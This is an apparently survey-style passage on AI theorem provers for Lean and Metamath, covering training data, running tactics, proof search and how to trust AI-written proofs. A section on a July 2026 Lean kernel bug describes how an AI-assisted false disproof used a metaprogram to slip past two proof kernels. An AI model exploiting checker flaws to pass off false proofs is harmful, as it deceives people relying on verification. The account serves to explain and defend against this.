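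Han and colleagues could not tell which of the nine PACT tasks matter, because they did not have the computing power to test them one by one. The two that look most like tactic prediction, next lemma and proof term, surprisingly helped less than the other seven. But the seven have about 16 million examples and the two have about 5 million, so the difference could be due to quantity. PACT does not replace pre-training, since the model trained on the seven tasks and tactics proved 46.0% of theorems with WebMath pre-training and 40.4% without it.

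The score could also be too high because the pre-training text contained proofs of the test theorems. Han and colleagues searched that text for the theorems' names and found 595 of them, in some cases with the proof. When they excluded these and another 160 theorems whose names they could not check, the best score fell only from 48.4% to 47.4%.

A bigger worry is that Han and colleagues assigned theorems to the training and test sets at random, so a test theorem can appear as a lemma in a training proof. Proof terms name every lemma, including those found by automatic tactics, so the model may have learned more about the test theorems from the nine tasks than from the tactic data. Theorems written later avoid this problem. In the five weeks after Han and colleagues extracted their data, mathlib gained 2,807 theorems, and the best PACT model proved 37.1% of them. Many of these were trivial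 lemmas, and the tactic `refl` alone proved 11.6% of the set, compared with 1.1% of the original test set. Without the lemmas that `refl` can prove, the model's score is about 30%, which is still good for theorems that often involve definitions missing from its training data. But Han and colleagues did not test the model trained only on tactics on this set, so the experiment does not show how much of PACT's advantage remains on new theorems.

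### Larger collections

Mathlib has grown since Han and colleagues counted 46,000 lemmas. *NanoProof* gives 255,000 proofs in 2026, and Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* puts the number of theorems at 285,000, many of them automatically generated. The supply of usable proof steps has grown more slowly, because people often write mathlib proofs directly as terms, which contain no tactics to copy. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) describes a method that expands these terms into sequences of proof states, so like PACT it makes use of the information in them.

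Human tactic proofs also need processing, because their writers often pack several steps into one line. The LeanTree tool breaks such lines into small steps and reruns the result in Lean. It failed on 9.5% of mathlib's tactic proofs, and the rest gave 92,927 proof trees with 287,000 steps, about twice what Lample and colleagues had in 2022.

Lean code outside mathlib is another source. *LEAN-GitHub* (2024) collected 28,597 theorems and 218,866 tactics from public repositories, and training on them improved models. *NanoProof* used 64 million tokens of raw source code from the same list of repositories and reports no gain. One possible reason is that raw code does not show the proof state before each tactic, though the two projects also used different models.

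Most of the growth in training data has come from synthetic data. *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (2025) presents LeanNavigator, a program that used mathlib to produce 4.7 million theorems with proofs. They contain 1 billion tokens, compared with 57 million in ReProver's training data, and a model trained on them outperformed ReProver on two test sets.

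A second method translates ordinary mathematics problems into Lean and has an existing prover solve them. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, built about 800,000 verified examples this way. They translated each formal statement back into English, dropped it if it no longer matched the original problem, and kept the rest only if at least one proof attempt passed Lean. Then they had a model rewrite each statement in five ways, such as a simpler or more general version, and had their own prover write a proof for each variant, which brought the total to about 2 million. To save computing time, they checked only that each new proof referred to the right statement, without running it through Lean. In a random sample of 2,000, 87.8% were valid, so roughly one in eight of the new examples contains a proof that Lean would reject.

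The largest of these collections is OProofs, which *OProver* (2026) describes as 1.77 million Lean statements with 6.86 million verified proofs. It comes to 51.8 billion tokens, including the reasoning that models wrote before their proofs. It also keeps failed attempts and Lean's error messages. Unlike a research library, it is mostly algebra (59.5%) and mostly at high-school level or below (about three quarters), with 4.8% at graduate level.

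Adding up the sizes of public collections overstates the total, because the collections share entries. *SFT-GRPO Data Overlap as a Post-Training Hyperparameter for Autoformalization* (2026) lists 104,000 problems in NuminaMath, 580,000 pairs of informal and formal text in Herald, and 1.13 million entries in Leanabell-Prover. Between 15 and 20% of the Leanabell-Prover entries duplicate entries in NuminaMath or Lean Workbook.

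Some training mixtures still include extra tasks, as PACT did. The mixture in *ProofOptimizer* (2025) combines Lean code from GitHub, translation from ordinary language into Lean, and a large set of generated theorems with proofs. It also includes a task in which the model is given the proof state before a tactic and predicts the tactic and the state that follows.

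## Running steps in the proof assistant, and what acceptance proves

A trained step generator only writes text, so a second program passes that text to the proof assistant, which runs it and returns a result. A prover that works step by step may repeat this exchange thousands of times for one theorem.

### One step through Lean

In the induction step of the proof at the beginning, the goal is n + (k + 1) ≤ m + (k + 1), and the hypotheses are `h`, that n ≤ m, and `ih`, that n + k ≤ m + k.

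The program first restores the proof state, because a search jumps between branches and the state it needs is often not the one Lean handled last. The program can keep earlier states in memory or replay the tactics that led to them. Either way, it must restore the imported files and open namespaces as well as the visible goal. An open namespace lets an author write `mod_self` for the lemma `nat.mod_self`.

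Lean then parses the text and, if the grammar is right, runs the tactic. For `apply Nat.succ_le_succ`, it looks up the lemma, matches the conclusion a + 1 ≤ b + 1 with the goal, and sets a to n + k and b to m + k. Other proposals for the same goal turn out differently:

| Proposed step | Result |
|---|---|
| `apply Nat.succ_le_succ` | one new goal, n + k ≤ m + k |
| `apply (Nat.succ_le_succ` | parsing error, because a bracket is missing |
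| `apply Nat.succ_mono_le` | error, because the library has no such lemma |
| `exact ih` | error, because `ih` proves a different statement |
| `exact Nat.add_le_add_right h (k + 1)` | the goal closes |

A tactic can run indefinitely, for example by rewriting with an equation whose right side contains its left side, so the program also sets a time limit. GPT-f and PACT dropped the steps that failed, while later provers show the model the error message so that it can correct itself.

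The last step in the table works because Lean's library already contains the example's theorem, under the name `Nat.add_le_add_right`. Citing it is the best proof in everyday work, but in a test on library theorems the program has to exclude it, because only earlier results are allowed. In Lean, those are the premises defined earlier in the same file or in imported files. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that finds this set for each theorem, which cut the average number of available premises from 128,000 to 33,000.

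### The cost of checking

A standard GPT-f search proposes up to 4,096 steps. If every step ran to PACT's limit of five seconds per tactic, one attempt at a theorem would take a single CPU core 5.7 hours. Most steps fail much sooner, but the GPU running the model can still sit idle while the proof assistant checks them. Lample and colleagues therefore gave each of their Lean provers 48 CPU cores, which cuts the worst case to about seven minutes.

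Metamath proofs take far less computation to check than Lean proofs, since a step only substitutes expressions and compares the results. Checking is light enough that Polu and Sutskever could write their own Metamath kernel in Python, a slow language. The extra time in Lean goes to automation such as `nlinarith`, so the prover needs fewer samples from the model but more processor time. Lample and colleagues developed their small Equations environment partly because Lean needs so much computing.

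Writing a whole proof at once requires only one check per attempt. Some researchers run even fewer checks. Leang and colleagues, for example, left many of their training proofs unchecked.

### Wrong verdicts along the way

The software that connects the model to the proof assistant can reject a correct proof. Yang and colleagues found that lean-gym, an earlier tool for running Lean from a program, misjudged 21.1% of correct proofs as incorrect, compared with 1.4% for LeanDojo. If lean-gym's errors fell evenly, a prover that found correct proofs for half of the test theorems would score only about 39%.

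False rejections can also misdirect a search. In HyperTree Proof Search, a goal becomes invalid when the proof assistant rejects every tactic sampled for it, and the search then discards any earlier step that depends on that goal. One wrongly rejected tactic may therefore cause the search to discard a step that could have led to a proof.

A faulty tactic can also report that a goal is closed but leave behind a proof term that the kernel later rejects. If the search called the kernel only at the end, it would by then have treated the goal as solved. Lample and colleagues therefore call the kernel after every tactic to type-check the piece of proof that the tactic added for each goal. The kernel cannot handle metavariables, the holes that later steps fill, so their program turns each hole into the input of a function. A proof with a hole ?b becomes a function that gives a proof for any b, and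 the kernel can check that function.

### Four questions about AI-written Lean

When the last goal closes and the kernel accepts the complete term, the formal statement follows from the axioms the proof uses. But it may not be the statement somebody meant to prove. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask before trusting Lean code, particularly if an AI wrote it.

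His first question is whether the Lean statement matches the informal one. He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If a theorem about a natural number n assumes n < 0, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such n exists.

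Checking a statement can be a lot of work when mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needs more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the definitions that matter for that statement take up about 5,600 lines. They include the definitions of the 26 exceptional "sporadic" groups, which Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked. He considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. That is reasonable, since a mistake in one of those definitions would probably make the classification false and so impossible to prove.

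The second question is whether the code compiles. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he ran the 13 million lines in a sandbox because code from an AI could in principle delete his files. His computer ran out of memory. He would not make any claims about the proof until he could compile it, which he did on a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory that Anthropic lent him.

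Two further checks are whether the proof uses only the expected axioms and whether a second kernel accepts it. Lean's command `#print axioms` does the first by listing the axioms a proof depends on. According to the Lean reference manual, a sound proof should need at most three: `propext`, which makes equivalent statements equal, `Quot.sound`, which governs quotients, and `Classical.choice`, which lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty type. If a proof or one of its lemmas contains `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, the list includes `sorryAx`, whereas the editor's check marks beside a theorem don't reveal a gap in an earlier lemma. In versions up to 4.28, the list also shows when a proof relies on a calculation done by compiled code, which the kernel does not check.

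In *The Footprint Moved*, the site Artificial Wasteland asks these four questions of its own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all the files, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. Eight theorems now depended on `Classical.choice`, which their pages did not list. This change was harmless, since the library had switched to a different proof of a lemma they used, but it means an axiom list is only valid for a particular version of Lean.

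Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be malicious. The current Lean manual puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. Someone trustworthy writes the statement in one file, and the prover supplies its proof in another. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, exports the proof term, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that the theorem is the one in the trusted file. According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user also lists the permitted axioms and can turn on a second kernel called nanoda. A person still has to make sure the trusted statement is right.

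### The kernel bug of July 2026

The fourth question became urgent on July 25, 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture holds that, starting from any positive integer, repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1 always leads to 1. The disproof was wrong, but it contained no `sorry`, and both the official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), explains how it passed.

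In Lean, a user defines a data type by listing the ways to build its values. The new type may appear inside another one, as when a tree consists of a list of smaller trees. For such a nested definition, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the containing type had a parameter that played no part in building its values, the parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression used as that parameter was enough to prove `False`, from which any statement follows. The part of Lean that reads ordinary source code would have caught the error, but Kumar's code bypassed it by using a metaprogram, a program that builds Lean objects, to send the definition straight to the kernel.

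Nanoda did check that place, but an unrelated bug kept it from verifying the type name in expressions that extract one field from a structure. The bad expression that the official kernel skipped was of this kind, so the same proof passed both checkers. Nanoda's developers had fixed their bug a week earlier. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he cannot rule out that the model had seen the bug report.

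On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. The release note, *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* in The Lean Language Reference, warns that the bug could be exploited even through comparator. Patrick Hulin had found a different, less serious kernel bug with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, the release note for its fix, that bug could be exploited only if the malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, which comparator prevents.

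Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that a proof assistant does not need to store proof terms. In the older design he favors, the programming language guarantees that only the kernel's rules can create a theorem. Storing proofs takes a lot of memory, and he suspects that it leads designers to put too much into the kernel. He knew of no case in which rechecking a stored proof with an independent program had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Such rechecking is the usual reason given for storing proofs. He grants that Isabelle has had soundness bugs of its own.

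Two days later de Moura supplied counterexamples. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. The disproof itself needed two bugs in two programs. This is good evidence that a second kernel helps, provided that users keep it up to date. But it only protects against mistakes that the two kernels do not share. The lean4lean kernel also had the July bug, because its developers had ported that part from the official kernel.

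De Moura thinks restricting metaprograms would not have solved the problem, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly. The kernel itself has to reject bad definitions. His team tightened the kernel's checks, and *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* lists its fixes for three more soundness issues found through AI adversarial testing.

Lean 4.35 added the command `lake check --paranoid`, which rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision, and the official kernel checked the proof. A bug in Lean's compiler could still make con-leche go wrong, so another of the four, con-ron, is a version written in Rust. Con-leche checks all of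 mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads. But external kernels do not yet scale to the largest AI-written proofs, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

These bugs matter mainly for agents that write entire Lean files. A step generator that proposes ordinary tactics for a fixed statement has little opportunity to exploit them.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems in mathematics. About 45% came with some Lean code. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the code as formalizations of many of the proofs, with more to follow, but lists no checks. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14. The three withdrawn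 papers shared a sign error and had no Lean code. The release's README file, as quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of some of the papers, warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed at that point that the formal statements matched the papers. By November 12, the Xena post gave a partial answer. Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. In paper 194, for example, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra open since 1960. The Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, so Lean has not checked the main result. Some of these files may have been unfinished when OpenAI published them. Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet applied the four tests systematically to the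 whole release, though he had no reason to expect failures. OpenAI had probably prepared for at least one of the tests, since the file for paper 194 is in a folder named ComparatorChallenges.

The checks are easiest when a statement is short and uses familiar definitions. One of the papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses mathlib's definition of the function. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for a misleading statement, and link to an independent replication of the check.

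The mathematician Benjamin Friedman also wants a person to understand the argument, which Buzzard's four questions don't cover. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, he writes that he believes results verified in Lean but regards that belief as an appeal to authority. He says he knows a theorem is true only after he has studied the proof and convinced himself.

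## Best-first search and the choice of the next goal

Running a step usually leaves new goals, and the prover has to choose which one to work on next. Open goals multiply much faster than a prover can expand them. If four of the 32 sampled steps work at every goal, and each leaves one new goal, there are 1,024 goals five steps into the proof, but a standard GPT-f search can expand only 128. GPT-f, PACT, Thor and ReProver all use best-first search, which always expands the open goal or state with the best score so far.

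### The queue and the cost of a goal

The search runs like this:

1. The program puts the theorem into a queue with a cost of 0.
2. It takes out the entry with the lowest cost.
3. The model writes candidate steps for that entry, and the program records the probability of each.
4. The proof assistant runs the candidates, and the program drops those that fail.
5. Each step that works leaves new goals. The program calculates their cost and adds them to the queue.
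6. The program goes back to step 2, unless it has a complete proof, the queue is empty or the budget has run out.

The cost comes from the model's own probabilities. If the steps $a_1, \dots, a_n$ lead from the theorem to a goal g, and the model gave step $a_i$ the probability $p_i$, then

$$c(g) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i.$$

Each step adds its negative log-probability to a goal's score, which is almost nothing when the model assigns the step a probability near 1 and grows as the step becomes less probable. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the goal with the lowest score is the one whose whole path has the highest probability under the model.

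Suppose the model proposes two valid steps for a theorem, A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.2, and each leaves one goal. The goals' scores are the negative natural logs of these probabilities, 0.69 and 1.61. The search expands the goal after A first, and the only valid step it finds there, A1, has probability 0.3. The goal after B also yields one valid step, B1, with probability 0.6.

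| Expansion | Taken from the queue | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the theorem (0) | A (0.69), B (1.61) |
| 2 | A (0.69) | B (1.61), A1 (1.90) |
| 3 | B (1.61) | A1 (1.90), B1 (2.12) |
| 4 | A1 (1.90) | B1 (2.12) and whatever A1 leads to |

After the second expansion, the search returns to B instead of following A deeper, although the model gave A more than twice the probability it gave B.

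This happens often, because a path's cost can only rise as it grows. Polu and Sutskever note that their search therefore tends to expand shallow goals first. In an extreme case, every goal has exactly two valid steps, each with probability 0.5 and each leaving one goal. All goals at the same depth then have the same cost, and the search finishes each level before starting the next. The first seven levels take 127 expansions, so a GPT-f search would reach a goal seven steps deep only with its 128th and last expansion. The search goes much deeper when the model is more confident. Ten steps in a row with probability 0.9 each have a total cost of 1.05, which is less than the cost of the single step B in the example.

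### Goals or whole states

GPT-f's queue holds single goals, while PACT's holds whole proof states. Both need some bookkeeping that the other avoids.

When each entry in the search queue is a single goal, a step that splits a goal in two adds two entries. Both get the same priority, so the search expands them one after the other, before anything that follows from them. The program records which goals belong together and marks the parent goal as proved once all of them have proofs. It has to prove each goal only once, no matter how many ways there are to prove the other.

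With whole states, each queue entry is a partial proof that lists every goal still open. If the first of two goals can be reduced in three different ways, the queue gets three states, each with its own copy of the second goal, and the search may have to prove that goal three times. Every step in a partial proof lowers a state's priority, including steps in branches that are already closed, whereas only the steps on its own path lower a goal's priority. A proof with many short branches therefore gets higher priority in GPT-f's queue than in one that holds states. Searching over whole states does make it possible to handle the metavariables that link goals in Lean; Metamath has no such metavariables.

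In PACT, Han and colleagues also discard any new state more than 128 steps deep, and add none while the queue holds more than 16 states. Once the queue is full, each expansion frees one place, which goes to the best new state, and the others are discarded. With the queue limit at 0, the queue has room for only one state, and the method becomes greedy depth-first search, which follows a single path and, unlike COPRA's depth-first search, cannot back up. With no limits and equal scores for all states, it becomes breadth-first search.

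The four provers used these settings in their standard tests:

| Prover | Queue holds | Limits on one attempt | Attempts per theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-f | goals | 128 expansions, 32 samples each | 4 |
| PACT | states | 512 expansions, 10 minutes, 5 seconds per tactic | 1 |
| Thor | states | 300 model queries, 500 seconds, 10 seconds per step | 1 |
| ReProver | states | 10 minutes, 64 candidates per state | 1 |

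Thor's queue has a maximum length of 32. Sampling took PACT about a second per state, so 512 expansions would take up most of the ten-minute limit, not counting the time Lean needs to run the tactics. Time limits like this make scores depend partly on hardware.

### GPT-f's learned value

A goal's priority in the queue depends on how confident the model was in the steps that led to it, not on whether the goal can be proved. If the model confidently writes 7 as the missing middle term in a proof of 3 + 2 = 5, the false goals 3 + 2 = 7 and 7 = 5 go to the front of the queue.

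Polu and Sutskever therefore taught the same network a second task. Each training text consists of the word GOAL, a goal, the word OUTCOME and a single letter, P if an earlier search had proved the goal and N if it had not. For a new goal g, the probability that the model gives to the letter P serves as an estimate f(g) of how provable the goal is. It takes one pass through the network, far less work than writing a step. The value of the goal is then

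$$V(g) = \prod_{g' \in \text{siblings}(g)} f(g'),$$

where the siblings of g are all the goals that the same step produced, including g itself. The product makes sense because proving one of them is useless unless the others have proofs too. Say the model gives 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 an estimate of 0.9 and 4 + 1 = 5 an estimate of 0.95. Both goals then have a value of about 0.86. If it gives 3 + 2 = 7 and 7 = 5 estimates of 0.05 each, their value is 0.0025, and the search leaves them for later.

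The search now picks the goal with the highest value instead of the one with the lowest cost. Depth no longer counts against a goal, so the search can follow a line of proof as long as its value estimates stay high.

A goal labeled N may still be true, because the label only means that one search, with one budget, did not prove it. So f estimates the chance that this particular prover succeeds, and it can be low for a true but hard goal. When the same goal had both labels, Polu and Sutskever kept P, which removes some of the noise.

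### Two rounds of practice

The labels have to come from searches, so training goes in rounds. In the first round, the model trained on human proofs attempts every theorem in the training set, searching by cost. Polu and Sutskever label the goals it visited, collect the proofs it found, and retrain the model from scratch on both tasks. They add the new proofs to the human ones, and the newly labeled goals to the goals from human proofs, which are all labeled P. The second round repeats this with the learned value guiding the search. Searching for these proofs took about 20,000 GPU hours per round, about 20 times as much as a standard evaluation.

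As a control, they retrained models on the new proofs alone, without the value task. The table gives the share of validation theorems proved in four attempts.

| Model | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M parameters, new proofs only | 34.8% | 38.2% | 38.3% |
| 160M parameters, new proofs and value | 34.8% | 39.3% | 40.7% |
| 700M parameters, new proofs only | 42.6% | 42.2% | 43.2% |
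| 700M parameters, new proofs and value | 42.6% | 44.6% | 47.2% |

For the larger model, nearly all of the improvement depended on the value. New proofs alone raised its score by 0.6 percentage points, about six theorems, while the version with the value gained 4.6 points. The smaller model gained more from the proofs than from the value. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the search. The models with a value also trained on an extra task, which may have helped them write better steps, as the extra tasks in PACT did. Their searches may also have found more proofs to learn from in the second round.

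The gain was also large on the synthetic divisions, where the 700-million-parameter model went from 32% to 47%. These proofs are so long that a search of 128 expansions fails if it takes many detours.

Overfitting in one of these rounds worsened the data for the next, although Polu and Sutskever had found that a model which overfits its training theorems often does no worse on new ones, and sometimes does better. They suspect that an overfitted model is too optimistic about the training theorems and stops exploring, so they stopped each round of training early. They expected more rounds to bring further gains but did not run any.

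### Starting over

Each attempt starts from an empty tree. The steps are sampled at random, so a second attempt can find a proof that the first missed. For their final results, Polu and Sutskever doubled the search to 256 expansions and varied the number of attempts with their best model.

| Attempts | Validation theorems proved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% |
| 4 | 47.3% |
| 8 | 51.3% |
| 16 | 54.1% |
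| 32 | 56.5% |

With four attempts, doubling the search from 128 to 256 expansions raised the success rate only from 47.2% to 47.3%, while each doubling of the number of attempts added 2.5 to 4.4 points. A search that goes wrong early seems to benefit more from a fresh start than from more time.

The figures also show that some theorems are much harder for the prover than others. After 32 attempts, more than 40% were still unproved. If every theorem had the same chance per attempt, then given the 42.9% rate after two attempts, 32 attempts would have proved practically all of them. Most of the remaining theorems must therefore have had a very small chance on each attempt.

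Polu and Sutskever used the test theorems only once, and their best model proved 56.2% of them in 32 attempts. That is well over twice the score of MetaGen-IL, the best earlier prover for Metamath, but Polu and Sutskever's model took up to 262,144 proposed steps per theorem.

### BFS-Prover and the case for simple search

Later provers often added a separate critic to best-first search or replaced it with Monte Carlo tree search, which also counts how often it has visited each part of the tree. HyperTree Proof Search is the main early example of the latter. In *BFS-Prover*, Xin, Xi and colleagues (2025) asked whether either change was necessary. They cite two common objections to plain best-first search, that it misses unlikely steps that work because it keeps following the ones the model rates most probable, and that its scoring penalizes long proofs.

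Their answer to the second objection is to divide by a power of the length. A state reached by L steps gets the score

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} \ln p(a_t \mid s_t)}{L^{\alpha}},$$

and the search takes the state with the highest score. With α = 0 this is the ordinary rule with the sign reversed. With α = 1 it is the average per step, so length no longer matters. BFS-Prover's main test used α = 0.5. In the example above, the goal after A1 then scores −1.90/√2 = −1.34, which beats the −1.61 of B, and the search goes deeper where it previously turned back.

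They answered the first objection mostly with restarts. BFS-Prover samples only two tactics per state, compared with GPT-f's 32, but makes up to 2,048 attempts at each theorem. Each attempt soon narrows to a few lines of proof, but because the tactics are sampled, different attempts follow different lines. The search therefore needs no rule for exploring.

The step generator has 7 billion parameters and trained on proofs that it had found itself, over ten rounds, in a collection of about 900,000 statements. On the miniF2F test problems it did better than two earlier provers that combined best-first search with a critic:

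| Prover | Critic | Attempts × samples × expansions | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2.5-StepProver | yes | 256 × 32 × 600 | 65.9% |
| HunyuanProver | yes | 600 × 8 × 400 | 68.4% |
| BFS-Prover | no | 2,048 × 2 × 600 | 70.8% |

BFS-Prover's lead over HunyuanProver is about six problems out of 244, and its score varied by 0.9 points. The three provers also had different models and training data, so the table shows that a prover could match the best of its time without a critic, but not whether a critic would have helped BFS-Prover. The evidence against Monte Carlo tree search is even weaker, because the only system in the comparison that uses it, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, scored 63.5% with a twelfth of BFS-Prover's budget and writes whole proofs rather than single steps.

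Combining searches with α at 0, 0.5 and 1 raised the share of problems BFS-Prover solved to 73.0%. Increasing the number of attempts 32-fold, from 64 to 2,048, added only 5.9 percentage points. The model was also trained on pairs of tactics for the same state, to prefer one from a finished proof over one that caused a Lean error. This added less than half a point, or about one problem.

Xin and colleagues observe that the average length of the proofs found in training grew as the model improved, from 10.2 tactics in one round to 16.7 in a later one, even though they kept α at 0 throughout training. This suggests that the penalty on long proofs matters less for a strong model, as expected if the model assigns each step a high probability. But each round also removed the statements that the prover had already solved, and the harder remaining ones probably needed longer proofs anyway.

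### BFS-Prover-V2

Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, kept the same kind of search and focused on training. They used about 3 million statements and dropped the tactics that the model found too obvious or too surprising. Whenever progress stalled, they used the current prover to solve all the old problems again and trained a fresh model on the cleaner proofs. The 7-billion-parameter version proved 82.4% of the miniF2F test problems, up from 73.0% for the first BFS-Prover at the same size, and a 32-billion-parameter version proved 86.1%. All three figures combine the results of several searches.

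The search samples three tactics per state, and its length factor is now 2. If every step has about the same log-probability, dividing the sum by L² gives a longer path a better score than a shorter one. This is nearly the opposite of GPT-f's preference for shallow goals, so best-first search behaves quite differently in the two systems.

The largest single gain, from 86.1% to 95.1% (22 more problems), came from adding a planner outside the search. The planner is a general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which proposes a list of intermediate claims in Lean. Several copies of the prover search for a proof of the first claim in parallel and stop when one succeeds. That claim then becomes a hypothesis for the rest of the proof. If the provers get stuck, the planner is given the claims already proved and writes a new plan, often with smaller steps. Splitting a long proof into short ones is another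 way to avoid the depth penalty, since each search starts again at depth zero.

Strong tactics also keep many proofs short. One competition problem defines a function f on the integers by f(n) = n − 3 for n ≥ 1000 and f(n) = f(f(n + 5)) otherwise, and asks for a proof that f(84) = 997. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which writes whole proofs, calculated the values one by one in over 2,000 lines. BFS-Prover-V2 needed a single call to `simp`, Lean's simplifier, with the two equations that define f. Proofs like this leave a search hardly anything to decide.

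Whole-proof generation also reached this level on miniF2F. In Xin and colleagues' own comparison, Goedel-Prover, a whole-proof model of the same size (32 billion parameters), proved 92.2% of the problems without a planner. On ProofNet's undergraduate problems, however, BFS-Prover-V2 proved 41.4% with its 32-billion-parameter model, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved 37.1% with 671 billion parameters.

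### Do strong models still need a value?

Some of the most capable provers still use a learned value function. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a Lean prover at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad that runs Monte Carlo tree search with one. The same model proposes steps and estimates the value, and the prompts differ only in one token that selects the task, much like GPT-f's OUTCOME keyword.

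The closest test is in *Reap* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model with only 1.7 billion parameters to write steps and estimate values, and used both in a Monte Carlo tree search. The model proved 195 of the 244 miniF2F test problems in 32 attempts, and 193 when every value was fixed at zero and the rest of the search was unchanged. The value estimates made the proofs slightly shorter but had little other effect, whereas GPT-f had gained four percentage points from its own. However, the model had learned from searches that used the value estimates, so the test measures only their effect after training. The search without them still used visit counts, so this was not a test of best-first search.

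Increasing the search steps per attempt sixteenfold, from 512 to 8,192, also did little, raising the number of solved problems from 188 to 195. Wang and colleagues also found that training changed the proofs. On 151 problems that the model could solve both before and after its practice rounds, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, while the median step grew from 19 characters to 66. The trained model puts more of the argument into each tactic, so the search makes fewer choices and Lean does more work at each step.

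## HyperTree Proof Search

In HyperTree Proof Search, Lample and colleagues adapted the search method of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess, shogi and Go, to proofs. Goals take the place of positions, and tactics take the place of moves. AlphaZero chooses each move with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many short simulations. Each simulation follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position the program has not examined. A neural network estimates how good that position is, and the program adds the estimate to the record of every move that led there. Later simulations favor moves with good records.

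### Why a proof is not a game

Unlike a chess program, a prover has to sample its moves, and one wrong move can leave a goal that has no proof. The search has to differ from chess search mainly because one tactic can leave several goals that all need proofs.

A proof can be set up as a two-player game in which one player chooses a tactic and the opponent chooses the hardest goal that the tactic leaves. Holophrasm, a Metamath prover from 2016, searched this way. But AlphaZero's search concentrates on the opponent's most likely replies, which is risky in a proof. If a tactic leaves two goals, one of which looks easy but is impossible to prove, a search that concentrates on the other goal may take a long time to reveal that the tactic is useless.

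Lample and colleagues avoid this by following all the goals at once. This is practical because most tactics leave only one or two goals, but it would not be in chess, where the opponent may have thirty replies.

### Goals as nodes, tactics as edges

HyperTree Proof Search stores its work as a hypergraph, a graph in which an edge can lead from one node to a set of nodes. The nodes are goals. Each tactic that runs without error becomes an edge (g, t, c), where g is the goal, t is the tactic and c is the set of goals that t leaves. If the tactic closes g, c is empty.

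In the proof of n + k ≤ m + k, for example, `induction k` is a single edge from the theorem to two goals, and `exact h` is an edge from the first of those goals to the empty set. A hypertree is a hypergraph without cycles. A proof is a hypertree that starts at the theorem and in which every branch ends in the empty set.

When two different tactics lead to the same goal, they share a node, so the search has to prove that goal only once. Every goal has one of three statuses:

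- A goal is solved if at least one of its tactics leaves nothing to prove, or leaves only solved goals.
- A goal is invalid if the proof assistant rejected every tactic sampled for it, or if every tactic that ran leads to an invalid goal.
- All other goals are unsolved.

The program updates these statuses throughout the hypergraph whenever it adds an edge, and it deletes tactics that lead to invalid goals. Even a true goal is labeled invalid if all the tactics the model samples for it fail, and the search then excludes it for the rest of the attempt.

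### Selection, expansion and back-propagation

The search repeats three stages until it finds a proof or runs out of expansions. For each tactic t at a goal g, it keeps a visit count N(g, t) and the total W(g, t) of the values recorded for that tactic in earlier rounds. The average, Q(g, t) = W(g, t) / N(g, t), estimates how likely the tactic is to lead to a proof.

**Selection.** Starting at the theorem, the program chooses a tactic, moves to all the goals that the tactic leaves, chooses a tactic for each of those, and continues until every branch ends in a solved goal or one it has not expanded. In Metamath and Lean, it chooses with AlphaZero's rule, PUCT:

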